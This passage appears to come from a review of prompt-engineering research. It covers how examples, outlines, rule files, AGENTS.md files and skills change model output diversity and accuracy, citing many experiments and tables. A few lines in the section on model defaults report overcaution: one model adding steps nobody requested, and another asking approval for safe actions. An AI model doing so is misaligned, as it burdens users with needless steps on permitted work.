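The model seems to have picked up how conventional the examples were. It was not copying their content, because no image from them became a frequent answer. Under the Bayesian account, three clichés are evidence that the list consists of clichés, and "time is a river" is an obvious next entry. The models also chose more images from nature, such as seeds, mist and fog, after examples about a tide, a storm and a drought. Examples fixed the form of the sentence as well. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B completed "nostalgia is" in many ways, including "to memory what a kaleidoscope is to vision", but with them the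 models mostly wrote that one thing is another.

Someone who writes such a prompt probably wants the sentence form but not the clichés. It is uncertain whether less common examples would help with a current chat model, since Fortier and colleagues tested examples only on base models, and the test of familiarity covered a single topic. Instruction-tuned models start from a narrower range of answers. The study prints twelve sample answers from four such models at three stages of training, and all twelve compare time to a river, even with no examples in the prompt.

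An outline can narrow a model's writing in a similar way. Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, had models write short outlines of four to six keywords on tone, format, perspective and focus, and then write a full text from each. They measured the variety of the texts by their entropy H, which is higher when a model's outputs are less predictable. For both of their methods, the order was the same:

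H(one fixed outline) < H(no outline) < H(a different outline each time)

Texts written from a single outline were more alike than texts written without one, while changing the outline made them more varied. With Qwen3 4B and a set of everyday open-ended requests, varying the outlines raised another model's rating of the texts' diversity from 2.1 to between 5.6 and 5.8 out of 10, and its rating of their quality slightly, from 7.0 to at least 7.4. A sample text that stays in the prompt probably works like a fixed outline, although the researchers did not test this. If so, an author who wants twenty different story ideas should change the sample with each request or replace it with changing keywords.

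### When copying is what the author wants

People who write prompts often want the model to copy an example's form. A company may want thousands of product descriptions in the same voice, and a program that reads a model's output needs the same fields in the same order every time. The only concern in such cases is that the model may copy the example's content too.

Sometimes a model should copy even the content of an example. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store their finished tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for each new task. The more closely a new input resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This lets the agent reuse solutions that worked, but it also leads the agent to repeat errors, which it may store again and so spread to later tasks.

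The researchers compared four rules for what to store. One agent, mostly run on GPT-4o mini, wrote programs to answer questions about health records, and another planned the path of a self-driving car.

| What the agent stored | Health-record questions answered correctly | Successful driving plans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a small initial set | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% |
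| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Tasks whose result passed a check against the correct one | 38.9% | 50.9% |

Imitating checked solutions more than doubled the accuracy of the agent that worked with health records. Storing everything made both this agent and the driving agent perform worse than storing nothing new. A third agent, which identified attacks on computer networks, gained only about 3 points from the strictest storage rule. For the driving agent, a language model's approval was too lenient a check, and the agent did worse with the approved plans than with the small initial set.

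## Prompts that leave out examples and task-specific detail

Some prompt writers leave out examples so that the model cannot copy from them. They also leave out details that suit only some inputs, and instead give the model goals, criteria or a general procedure. These zero-shot designs omit different things and so prevent different kinds of overfitting. The short prompts below are illustrations, most of them for the trip adviser.

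### Seven zero-shot designs

The simplest design is a plain instruction:

```
Plan a seven-day trip for the traveller described below.
```

Without a sample itinerary, the model has no hotel, layout or bus strike to copy. But the prompt also states no requirements, so the model falls back on its defaults for visas, weather and everything else.

When a task needs several steps of reasoning, one sentence can take the place of worked solutions. Suzgun and Kalai (2024), in *Meta-Prompting*, credit this idea to Kojima and colleagues (2022):

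```
A school needs 150 pens, and a shop sells them in packs of 12.
How many packs should the school buy?
Let's think step by step.
```

The model writes its own steps, so it can't take unsuitable ones from an example, as the models Wang and colleagues tested did. The sentence is useful mainly with models that aren't reasoning models.

For longer tasks, the author can state the result and let the model choose how to reach it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* suggests separate headings for the goal, the criteria for success, the constraints and the point at which to stop:

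```
Goal: a seven-day plan that the traveller could book today.
Success: the plan fits the budget and dates, names the papers
needed at each border, and has an indoor alternative for every
outdoor activity.
Limits: never make a booking.
Stop: if the budget or the dates are missing, ask for them.
```

This prompt omits the procedure. A script such as "first choose the cities, then the hotels" would suit a traveller with no plans, but not one who has already booked flights to Xi'an. OpenAI explains that earlier models needed such scripts to stay on track, but that scripts can narrow GPT-5.5's search for a solution and make its answers mechanical. It recommends reserving words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for rules without exceptions.

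A rule with its reason can do the work of a sample:

```
Tell travellers which papers they need, because border officers
turn back people who lack them.
```

A sample itinerary with a note on Chinese visas might lead the model to mention only visas, or only China. A prompt that instead gives the reason for the note also covers an expiring passport or a stopover permit, even if the author never thought of them, but the author relies on the model to work out these cases.

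If the layout matters, a template with placeholders can show it:

```
Day [number], [town]
Morning: [activity]
If it rains: [indoor alternative]
```

The template sets the format without giving the model content to copy, although the model may conclude that every day needs a morning activity. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar describes a similar technique for the tools that an agent can call. A to-do list tool accepts three values for a task's status: pending, in progress and completed. These values hint at how to use the tool, so the developers don't need examples.

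Suzgun and Kalai went further and wrote a single prompt for all tasks, a method they call meta-prompting. In shortened form:

```
You oversee a team of experts. Break the task into parts, write
instructions for an expert on each part, check the results, and
then give a final answer.
```

The method works as a loop:

1. A program gives the model this prompt and the task.
2. The model writes either a final answer or instructions for an expert, such as a poet or a mathematician.
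3. The program sends those instructions to a new copy of the same model, which sees nothing else, and adds the reply to the first model's history.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The author writes nothing about the particular task, so the prompt contains no rules that fit only some of the task's inputs. Each expert also starts with a fresh context, so earlier drafts can't act as unintended examples. Suzgun and Kalai tested the method with GPT-4 on eight tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, chess problems and sonnets that had to contain three given words. On average it scored 17.1% higher than plain prompting. But this version could also run Python code and call the model many times, so the wording alone does not explain the gain. The prompt is also not entirely free of examples, since it includes a sample request to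 a mathematics expert to show the format.

In the last design, analogical prompting, the model writes its own examples:

```
Recall three problems that resemble the one below and solve
them. Then solve the one below.
```

In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed having the model write its own examples for each question, so that the examples suit the question and nobody has to write them by hand. On several reasoning benchmarks, this did better than both "Let's think step by step" and hand-written worked examples. It avoids relying on a fixed set of examples that resemble only some inputs, but the model may repeat a mistake from its own examples, as Xiong and colleagues' agents repeated the errors they had stored.

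### Why fewer details should help, and why they may not

The argument for these designs is that a model overfits by mistaking concrete details in the prompt, such as a layout, a region or a list of special cases, for part of the task. A zero-shot prompt contains fewer of these details, so the model should do about as well on unusual inputs as on typical ones.

The Bayesian account only partly supports leaving out examples, because doing so prevents the narrowing that examples cause but not the narrowness that comes from training. In the invented case of the three bulleted itineraries, leaving them out would keep the probability that the task requires lists at 0.1 instead of raising it to 0.75. If training had instead given the model a prior of 0.9, leaving them out would keep the probability at 0.9, while one sample in prose would rule the requirement out.

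Models often fall back on narrow defaults, such as the river in Fortier and colleagues' metaphors. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra tends towards lists and tables and may repeat the same phrases across sessions. The GPT-5.5 guide lists stock features of model-made web pages that developers may want to rule out, such as nested cards and decorative gradients.

The table compares some defaults of two recent models, according to OpenAI and to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*.

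| What the prompt leaves open | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | Detailed, with much formatting | Longer than earlier Opus models' |
| Unclear requests | Asks more questions than earlier models | May add steps that nobody requested |
| Handing work to copies of itself | May do so less than the developer wants | Does so more readily than earlier Opus models |
| Checking its own work | May test small changes more than they need | Checks without being told |

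OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes GPT-5.6 as more concise by default than GPT-5.5, so a prompt that did not mention length would also have produced shorter answers after a move to the newer model. Stating the requirement is not a permanent solution, because an old instruction can add to a new default. "Be concise" can make GPT-5.6's answers too brief, and telling Opus 5 to verify its work makes it check too much.

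General wording can also have effects its author did not intend. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 may report fewer bugs if a code-review prompt includes the instruction "be conservative". OpenAI warns that repeating an instruction such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe actions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, report a much larger effect of general wording. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 and various rule files on 58 tasks that it solved only some of the time. Rule files picked at random from public projects raised the share of solved tasks from 50.0% to 63.8%, as did a set of best-practice rules. Rules for the wrong kind of programming (58.6%) did about as well as suitable ones (56.9%). The researchers conclude that having any rules makes the model work more carefully. But in their next experiment,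 the agent solved 60.3% of the same tasks with no rules. Since the baseline varied by 10 points between two runs, much of the apparent gain may be chance.

### What the laboratories advise

Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend leaner prompts for their recent models. Anthropic reports that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions that precede every user's request, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. *Arbiter* (2026), an analysis from March, put that prompt at 1,490 lines, five times as long as the one for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. If the prompt was still that long in July, the cut left fewer than 300 lines.

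One old instruction was to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. That was wrong for some very complex code and for users who prefer more comments. Under the new prompt, the agent should write code that matches its surroundings in "comment density, naming, and idiom". This rule works without examples in the prompt because the user's code provides them. Shihipar also advises against giving examples of how to use tools, because they confine the newest models to "a certain exploration space".

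The 80% figure overstates how much guidance disappeared, because some of the detail still reaches the model. Anthropic moved the instructions for code review and verification into skills, which are separate files that the agent opens when it needs them, and moved instructions for using tools into the tools' descriptions.

OpenAI reports that in a sample of its internal coding-agent runs, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15%, with 41–66% fewer tokens and 33–67% lower cost. It describes these ranges as "directional" and advises developers to test the change on their own tasks by removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same tests. It recommends keeping any example that encodes "a product requirement" or corrects "a measured gap".

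Neither company states how many tasks it used or how much scores varied between runs, so it is hard to tell how large a loss Anthropic's tests could have missed. Khatri (2026) calculates in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* that a study of this kind needs about 120–200 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Coding tests usually check whether a program works, so they may not detect changes in comment style, the kind of thing the deleted instructions governed. The results also don't cover writing, customer service or travel advice.

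OpenAI's 10–15% figure is weak evidence about examples in particular, because the leaner prompts may also have left out repeated instructions and unnecessary tools. A developer who reruns the same tests after each cut, as OpenAI advises, can also end up selecting a prompt that overfits those tests, unless they set some cases aside.

Advice differs even within one company. OpenAI's general guide to prompt engineering says that the company's GPT models benefit from more explicit instructions on how to do a task. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking* reports that the company suggests everyday users include a goal, context, an output format and boundaries, all optional. It prefers one or two hard rules, such as leaving approved dates unchanged, to a script.

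OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is better at following long instructions but also more sensitive to anything in its context. Unclear guidance in a skill file can make it stop early. OpenAI's guide includes eleven sample prompts, many of them meant to correct Astra's defaults, and one lists phrases the model should avoid. A developer who has just shortened a prompt for GPT-5.6 may therefore have to add detail again for GPT-6. For Opus 5, Anthropic still recommends examples for one purpose, setting the style of the messages the model writes to users while it works.

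### Independent tests with coding agents

Outside researchers have tested shorter prompts mainly by removing context files. These files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contain notes on a software project, and an agent reads them before each task.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from lesser-known ones whose developers had written a context file. Files written by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second. The developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the model-written files raised costs by 20–23% and the developers' files by up to 19%.

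The agents did follow the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Success may not have improved partly because the tests accept any working solution, so an agent gains nothing by following a project's conventions. For the lesser-known projects, the researchers also had a model write precise task descriptions, which left fewer gaps for a context file to fill.

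Khatri's own experiment gave similar results. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Khatri traced the near misses to faulty programming, not to missing knowledge of the project. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could have missed a moderate effect. One project's file warned that its full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and this seemed to help Claude, which ran the full suite a third less often and finished almost a quarter sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex did not get faster.

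Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found a larger time saving. On 124 small code changes, Codex's median running time was 28.64% shorter with an AGENTS.md file, and its median output was 16.58% shorter. They did not test whether the code was correct. They also included only projects whose files described the architecture and conventions, which may explain why their agents used less effort with the files while those of Gloaguen and colleagues used more.

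Results for skills are similar. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested 31 published web development skills on matching projects. To separate the effect of a skill's content from that of its length, they also ran each task with an irrelevant skill of equal length. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of tasks solved within two attempts, compared with no skill.

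| Model | Matching skill | Irrelevant skill of equal length | Effect of the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

The extra length caused most of the loss for Sonnet and Qwen, while the content caused most of it for the other two models. The most reliable losses were on easy tasks, at 4.0 to 10.7 points. Yang and Fan suggest that a skill holds constant some choices, such as the text on a button, that a model would otherwise vary on its second attempt. This resembles overfitting to examples.

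Yang and Fan took five cases where a skill had helped and removed one part of the skill at a time. Rules about what not to do were the most useful part. Example code raised the three weaker models' scores by 4.2 points on average but lowered Sonnet's. Five cases is a small sample, and Yang and Fan chose them because the skill had worked. Across all their cases, a skill's effect on one model hardly predicted its effect on another, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.12.

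Task-specific detail helps most when it supplies something the model lacks. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model, with tasks that require several rounds of tool calls. Doubling the prompt's length by repeating it raised the score only from 22.9 to 23.6, whereas adding two relevant instructions raised it to 36.0. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), a detailed prompt raised the accuracy that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved by about one point. Qwen3-30B never improved on its starting accuracy with a simple prompt, but gained 2.4 to 9.3 points in individual runs with the detailed one.

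Even a weak model does not need to be told what it can find out for itself. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) wrote three small programs whose intended behaviour was not visible in the code. In one, a rule denying access had to override an equal-priority rule allowing it, which was stated only in the accompanying description. A small model failed all three attempts at each task without the description and succeeded every time with it. Descriptions that restated readable code made no difference. In another test, 38 words of documentation worked as well as 664 words containing the same five facts. On real problems from ten projects, where the agents could read the source code, documentation gave no benefit.

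Details can also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that follow an old file instead of the current code. An author who shortens a prompt should therefore first cut what the model already does or can look up, and keep what it cannot learn elsewhere, such as the company's rule on visas.

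## When leaving out examples helps and when it hurts

Examples, like other details in a prompt, are worth including only if they give the model information it lacks. Whether they do depends on the model's strength and the kind of task. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that compare scores for the same prompt with and without examples.

### Mathematics

Worked examples became popular because they helped the models of 2022 with school mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison between prompts with and without examples on newer, instruction-tuned open models. These included Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. They tested the models on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 5,000 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Both kinds of prompt told the model to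 reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

Prompts with examples did better at first because of a fault in the scoring. Common testing programs take the last number in a model's output as its answer to a GSM8K problem. A model without examples might put 18 in a box, as instructed, and then mention the 7 days of the week. The program would read 7 and mark the answer wrong. The examples ended with "So the answer is" and a number, so models that had seen them tended to finish in a form the program could read.

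Cheng and colleagues checked this by blanking out parts of the examples under the old scoring. Scores fell when they replaced the questions with "xxx", fell further when they also replaced the solutions but kept the closing phrase, and returned to the zero-shot level when they replaced everything. They then changed the scoring program to read the number in the box. With all answers scored this way, eight examples usually did no better than none, whichever of seven methods they used to choose them. Changing the number of examples raised GSM8K scores by about 0.2 points at best, and on MATH nearly every set of examples did worse than none.

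Examples clearly raised the accuracy of the weaker models Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. But Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B already did best without them, so even small models can do better without examples in mathematics. Examples with solutions by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, did better than traditional examples and occasionally beat the zero-shot prompt by a small margin. Full worked solutions lowered the accuracy of all five reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested.

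Cheng and colleagues then damaged the examples by replacing half the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most cases the accuracy of three Qwen2.5 models hardly changed, and the largest sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced. The researchers conclude that strong models largely ignore examples. They also report that Qwen2.5 7B gave little attention to the examples as it wrote its answers.

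Adding examples can change which questions a model gets wrong even when the number of errors barely changes. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but it missed only 91 questions both times. The examples corrected 92 answers and introduced 91 new errors, affecting about one question in seven. The model may have used the examples' content, or their presence alone may have changed its answers to borderline questions, as rewording does.

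### One to eight labelled examples

Sorting texts into categories gives less uniform results. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, gave five models the same 200 articles from AG News and asked for one of four topics: world, sports, business, or science and technology. They measured performance by the F1 score, which for each topic combines precision (the share of articles given the label that deserve it) and recall (the share deserving the label that get it):

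F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the average over the four topics, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
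| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

GPT-4o mini improved by 0.052 with eight examples, but with only 200 articles a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The gain for Gemini is even less certain. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming gains of this size would take at least 700 articles.

The changes in the Llama models are too large to be explained by which articles the researchers happened to draw. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.34 from a single example. One article can't teach a model four topics, so the example probably showed it what an answer should look like. With eight examples, its score collapsed again. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that the longer prompt overwhelmed the model, which is doubtful because the model can read 128,000 tokens. Pecher and colleagues generally got better and steadier results with two examples per label,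 which would be eight examples for the four topics here, so the collapse may be due to this particular prompt.

Llama 3.3 70B scored highest of the five models without examples, but its score fell by 0.27 with two examples. Dwivedi and Soni argue that a few examples make a capable model deliberate instead of simply naming the topic, and that more examples make it answer briefly again. Another possibility is that a prompt with fewer than four examples leaves out at least one topic, which may bias a model towards the topics it has seen. The partial recovery at five and eight examples fits both explanations, but neither explains why Llama 4 Scout did better with two examples than with five.

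These results come from one dataset, and for each number of examples the researchers used one fixed selection, ordered by topic. Since the order of examples alone can change accuracy, another selection might produce different curves.

The scores for Llama 3.3 70B also depend on a corrected parser, the program that extracts the label from the model's answer. When the prompt included five examples, the original parser found no label in 76% of the answers, giving an F1 of 0.256, which a more flexible parser raised to 0.785. This fault mostly penalised prompts with examples, unlike the scoring fault Cheng and colleagues found, which penalised prompts without them.

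It isn't clear what went wrong with the first parser. Dwivedi and Soni quote a typical failure, a long sentence ending with the label "World". The parser code they print searches for that word anywhere in the answer, so it should have found the label. They also limited answers to 20 tokens, and the label comes at about the 23rd token of the quoted sentence. The figures for this model therefore need confirmation, although its score without examples, where the first parser failed least, is probably about right.

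A broader test of an older model found that examples improved accuracy slightly on average. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) ran GPT-4o mini on six datasets with 200 questions each. Average accuracy was 74.5% without examples, 76.9–77.8% with 100 to 300 fixed examples, and 78.3% with the five examples most similar to each question, which a search program picked from a pool of 300. On elementary mathematics, the similar examples raised accuracy from 54.5% to 66.0%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy was highest without examples (90.0%).

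Krazius and colleagues report no significant differences, but they compared only the best result on each dataset with the second best, and both often came from prompts with examples. Their tests therefore don't show whether prompts with examples do better than prompts without them. In mathematics, the prompts asked for only the answer option, so the model could not write out steps. This may be why examples helped here but not in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

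Examples seem to matter most for models without instruction tuning. *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, tested prompts with zero, four and eight examples. Instruction-tuned models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did well without examples. Adding examples improved their scores only a little, often by no more than the variation between runs, and sometimes lowered them slightly. Some models without instruction tuning gained more than ten points. Eight examples were not consistently better than four.

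### When more examples lower accuracy

Adding examples to a prompt can improve a model's performance up to a point, after which more examples make it worse. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) call this over-prompting in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. They tested seven models on sorting software requirements into functional ones, which describe what a program does ("the system emails a receipt"), and non-functional ones, which describe a quality it must have ("pages load within two seconds"). The prompts contained 0 to 160 examples.

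The researchers chose the examples at random, by similarity of meaning, or by shared unusual words. The last method worked best for every model except the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B. On PURE, the larger of their two datasets with 6,118 labelled sentences, the models responded to more examples in different ways:

| Model | Effect of adding examples on PURE |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B | Peak at about 5–20 examples, then a gradual decline |
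| DeepSeek-V3 | Peak at about 5–20 examples, then level |
| Mistral 7B | Steady improvement |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Decline from the start |

When the models had to sort requirements from the smaller dataset, PROMISE, into 12 classes, the performance of the two GPT models no longer declined much. DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples, while Gemma and the two Llama models declined steeply. There is more to learn in a task with 12 classes, and the larger models could use the extra examples.

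Each prompt contained the examples most similar to the sentence in question, so increasing the number from 20 to 160 also added less and less relevant ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether the decline came from the number of examples, their falling relevance or the length of the prompt.

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) tested length separately by padding prompts in two ways. Accuracy rose at first, but fell below that of a prompt with no examples as the prompts grew longer. The paper concludes that length alone can cause the loss. It also finds that examples can distract a model from the problem it has to solve. It suggests extracting the useful knowledge from the examples so that only the new question remains in the prompt, much as Wang and colleagues did with worked solutions.

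Tang and colleagues recommend testing each model to find its best number of examples. With the best number for Llama 3.1 8B, they beat the best earlier system on PROMISE by one percentage point. But they chose that number using the same dataset they reported results on, so some of the gain may come from overfitting the number of examples to that dataset.

### Hundreds of examples

Recent models can read prompts long enough for many-shot prompting, which uses hundreds or thousands of examples. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found that it beat few-shot prompting on a range of tasks. They also found that using the most examples did not always give the best results, as *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes in a study of translation between languages with little training data.

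Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) reran Agarwal and colleagues' reasoning tasks on GPT-4.1 in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*. Using many examples instead of a few raised accuracy by more than one point on only eight tasks, all from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. On a set of competition problems from MATH, accuracy fell from 86.3% with eight examples to 82.3% with several hundred. On GSM8K and the hard science questions of GPQA, accuracy changed by less than a point.

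On the eight tasks, 100 to 150 examples raised average accuracy from 87.1% to 91.0%, but used about 42,000 tokens per question instead of 2,300. Honda and colleagues chose these tasks because many examples had helped there, so a prompt author should expect a smaller gain on a new task.

GPT-4.1 also read all the examples once and wrote a summary of what they taught, the "cheat sheet" of the title. With this summary and two examples to show the format, accuracy was 90.0% using about 2,000 tokens, so most of what the examples taught could be put into words.

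The summary worked less well on one task, which asks whom a pronoun refers to. The correct answer is "ambiguous" unless logic settles the question, but the summary encouraged common sense, so the model guessed. Because the summary was ordinary text, the researchers could trace the error much more easily than they could have in a list of 150 examples. They deleted the faulty passage and added an explicit instruction not to use outside knowledge, and accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%.

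Tasks with many categories benefit most from very long prompts. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) report in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that performance on many such datasets kept improving up to thousands of examples. This is probably because a model needs to see each category at least once, and often several times. They also found that example order mattered less in long prompts than in short ones, although grouping examples by label hurt performance.

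*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) distinguishes tasks by how a model can use the examples. In some tasks, the model only needs to find the few examples most like the new input. The strongest models tested still did well on these with 64,000 tokens of examples. In other tasks, the model has to combine evidence from all the examples, and many models got much worse at these with only 16,000 tokens. For the shop, finding an old email almost identical to the new one would be the easier kind of task, while working out an unwritten rule about urgency from a thousand emails would be the harder kind.

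The choice of examples also matters less when there are many of them. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets covering translation, summarising, reasoning and classification. With 64 examples, careful selection methods significantly beat random choice in only 18 of 216 comparisons. Performance generally rose as examples were added, levelled off, and began to decline as the prompt approached the model's length limit. On summarising, where each example is long, performance began to decline once the examples filled much of the prompt.

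The paper's explanation is that 64 random examples already cover over 80% of the range of the full dataset. Using 64 examples should also reduce overfitting, because a coincidence shared by three emails is unlikely to hold across 64. But if all 64 emails came from the same source, they would still share whatever is typical of that source, and the paper's tests did not include inputs from other sources.

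### Rules that are easier to show than to state

Some rules are hard to put into words at all. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule of this kind. Each square of a grid holds a fruit, and the model sees a walk between neighbouring squares, written as a list of 48 to 80 fruits. From this list it can work out which fruits are neighbours, but not which direction is "right", because the map could be rotated or mirrored. To ask which fruit lies two steps to the right of a given one, the researchers therefore defined the direction with pairs, such as lime and fig, and had the model complete a new pair.

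Models did badly when given only the current map and its pairs. The researchers then added solved puzzles with the same grid but different arrangements of fruit, so that the model could not copy the answers. The accuracy of three Qwen3 base models rose as the number of solved puzzles increased from 0 to 32, with smaller gains towards the end. Nine models from seven families improved with added examples. Even OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra needed them, and it reached over 80% accuracy with 32.

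The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the map from the models' internal activity, and these worked equally well however many solved puzzles the prompt contained. But deleting the map harmed the predictions more when the prompt contained solved puzzles. The models had built the map in either case, and the examples seem to have led them to use it. This suggests that examples can do more than show the form of the answer, though an artificial puzzle is very different from a company's house style. Solved examples from different settings also improved results on web tasks, the board game Othello and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

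### Codebooks written for people

Social scientists write codebooks that give rules to the people who label their data. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) used three such codebooks from experimental economics as prompts. One tells annotators how to separate promises from empty talk in players' chat messages. The other two define levels of strategic thinking, a scale for how many steps ahead a player reasons about other players. The researchers removed passages that only matter to human annotators, such as payment details, and otherwise kept the wording almost unchanged.

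They tested two larger models, GPT 5.4 and Qwen3.5 397B, and two smaller ones, GPT 5.4-nano and Qwen3.5 9B. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the label that two human annotators had agreed on. The table shows how often GPT 5.4 was correct, depending on what the prompt contained.

| Prompt | Promises | Strategic thinking (voting game) | Strategic thinking (coordination games) |
|---|---|---|---|
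| One line on the categories | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| One line and the codebook's examples | 89.8% | 84.8% | 70.0% |
| Full codebook without its examples | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Full codebook with its examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| Number of examples | 21 | 13 | 5 |

The 82–88% in the last full prompt is GPT 5.4's result. With the same prompts, the two small models reached 68–83% and Qwen3.5 397B reached 78–87%.

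Detail mattered most for strategic thinking, where the model had to learn the categories. With a one-line description, GPT 5.4 scored about 50%, and adding either the written definitions or the examples raised this by 20 to 37 points. When the prompt already had the full definitions, the examples added at most 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

The pattern was different for promises. The written codebook added only one point, while the 21 examples added 14 to 17. The concept of a promise is familiar to any model, but the boundary between a promise and empty talk is partly a convention. The two annotators agreed only moderately before they resolved their differences (0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The examples may have shown the codebook's boundary better than its definitions did. Çelebi and Penczynski point out that the larger number of examples could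 also explain the difference.

Reasoning did not make up for missing information. Letting GPT 5.4 reason at length from the one-line prompt lowered its agreement on the voting game by 11.5 points, and with the full codebook it made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. Changing the layout and wording of the full-codebook prompt also had almost no effect on GPT 5.4, which agrees with Pecher and colleagues' finding that clear instructions usually make results steadier. The smaller models did better on the voting game with shorter background sections.

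Economics experiments are a favourable case, because players write short messages within fixed rules and the codebooks are unusually precise. The researchers also dropped every message the annotators disagreed on, and those are probably the hardest. The examples and the test messages concern the same kinds of experiment, so the results don't show how the examples would affect unfamiliar inputs.

A smaller study gives much weaker evidence in the same direction. Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, had two AI tools rate how much thinking school mathematics tasks require, using a guide with four levels, from reciting facts to solving open problems with no set procedure. The tools were Google's Gemini and Coteach, which is made for teachers and built on Anthropic's Claude. Each rated 12 tasks, first with the guide alone and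 then with the guide and eight rated examples, two per level.

After the researchers added examples to the guide, Gemini's score rose from 58% to 67% and Coteach's from 50% to 75%. On 12 tasks, that is one more correct answer for Gemini and three more for Coteach, and chance could easily produce changes of this size. In the seven weeks before the examples were added, Gemini had moved to a newer version, and three of its answers had changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Coteach had scored 75% without examples at the start of those seven weeks, so the examples only brought it back to its earlier score. The researchers also changed the guide's file format when they added the examples, which may have contributed to the gains.

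Examples did not help with the three open problems, all of which Gemini misjudged with examples in the prompt. One is to write an equation for the price of any number of T-shirts. In an earlier study by the same group, tools often took the clearly stated prices in this task as a sign that it follows a set procedure. The task is demanding because it gives no procedure, and two examples per level may be too few to convey a criterion that depends on what a task leaves out.

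Examples also help only partly when the labels follow an outdated convention. Tang and colleagues' 12 classes came from an old version of an international standard for software quality. After the researchers relabelled the data to match the current version, GPT-4o's best F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.905, and all the models peaked with fewer examples. Part of the gain may come from having 9 classes instead of 12, but the results also suggest that a model needs fewer examples when the labels match what it learned in training.

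### Conditions and expected effects

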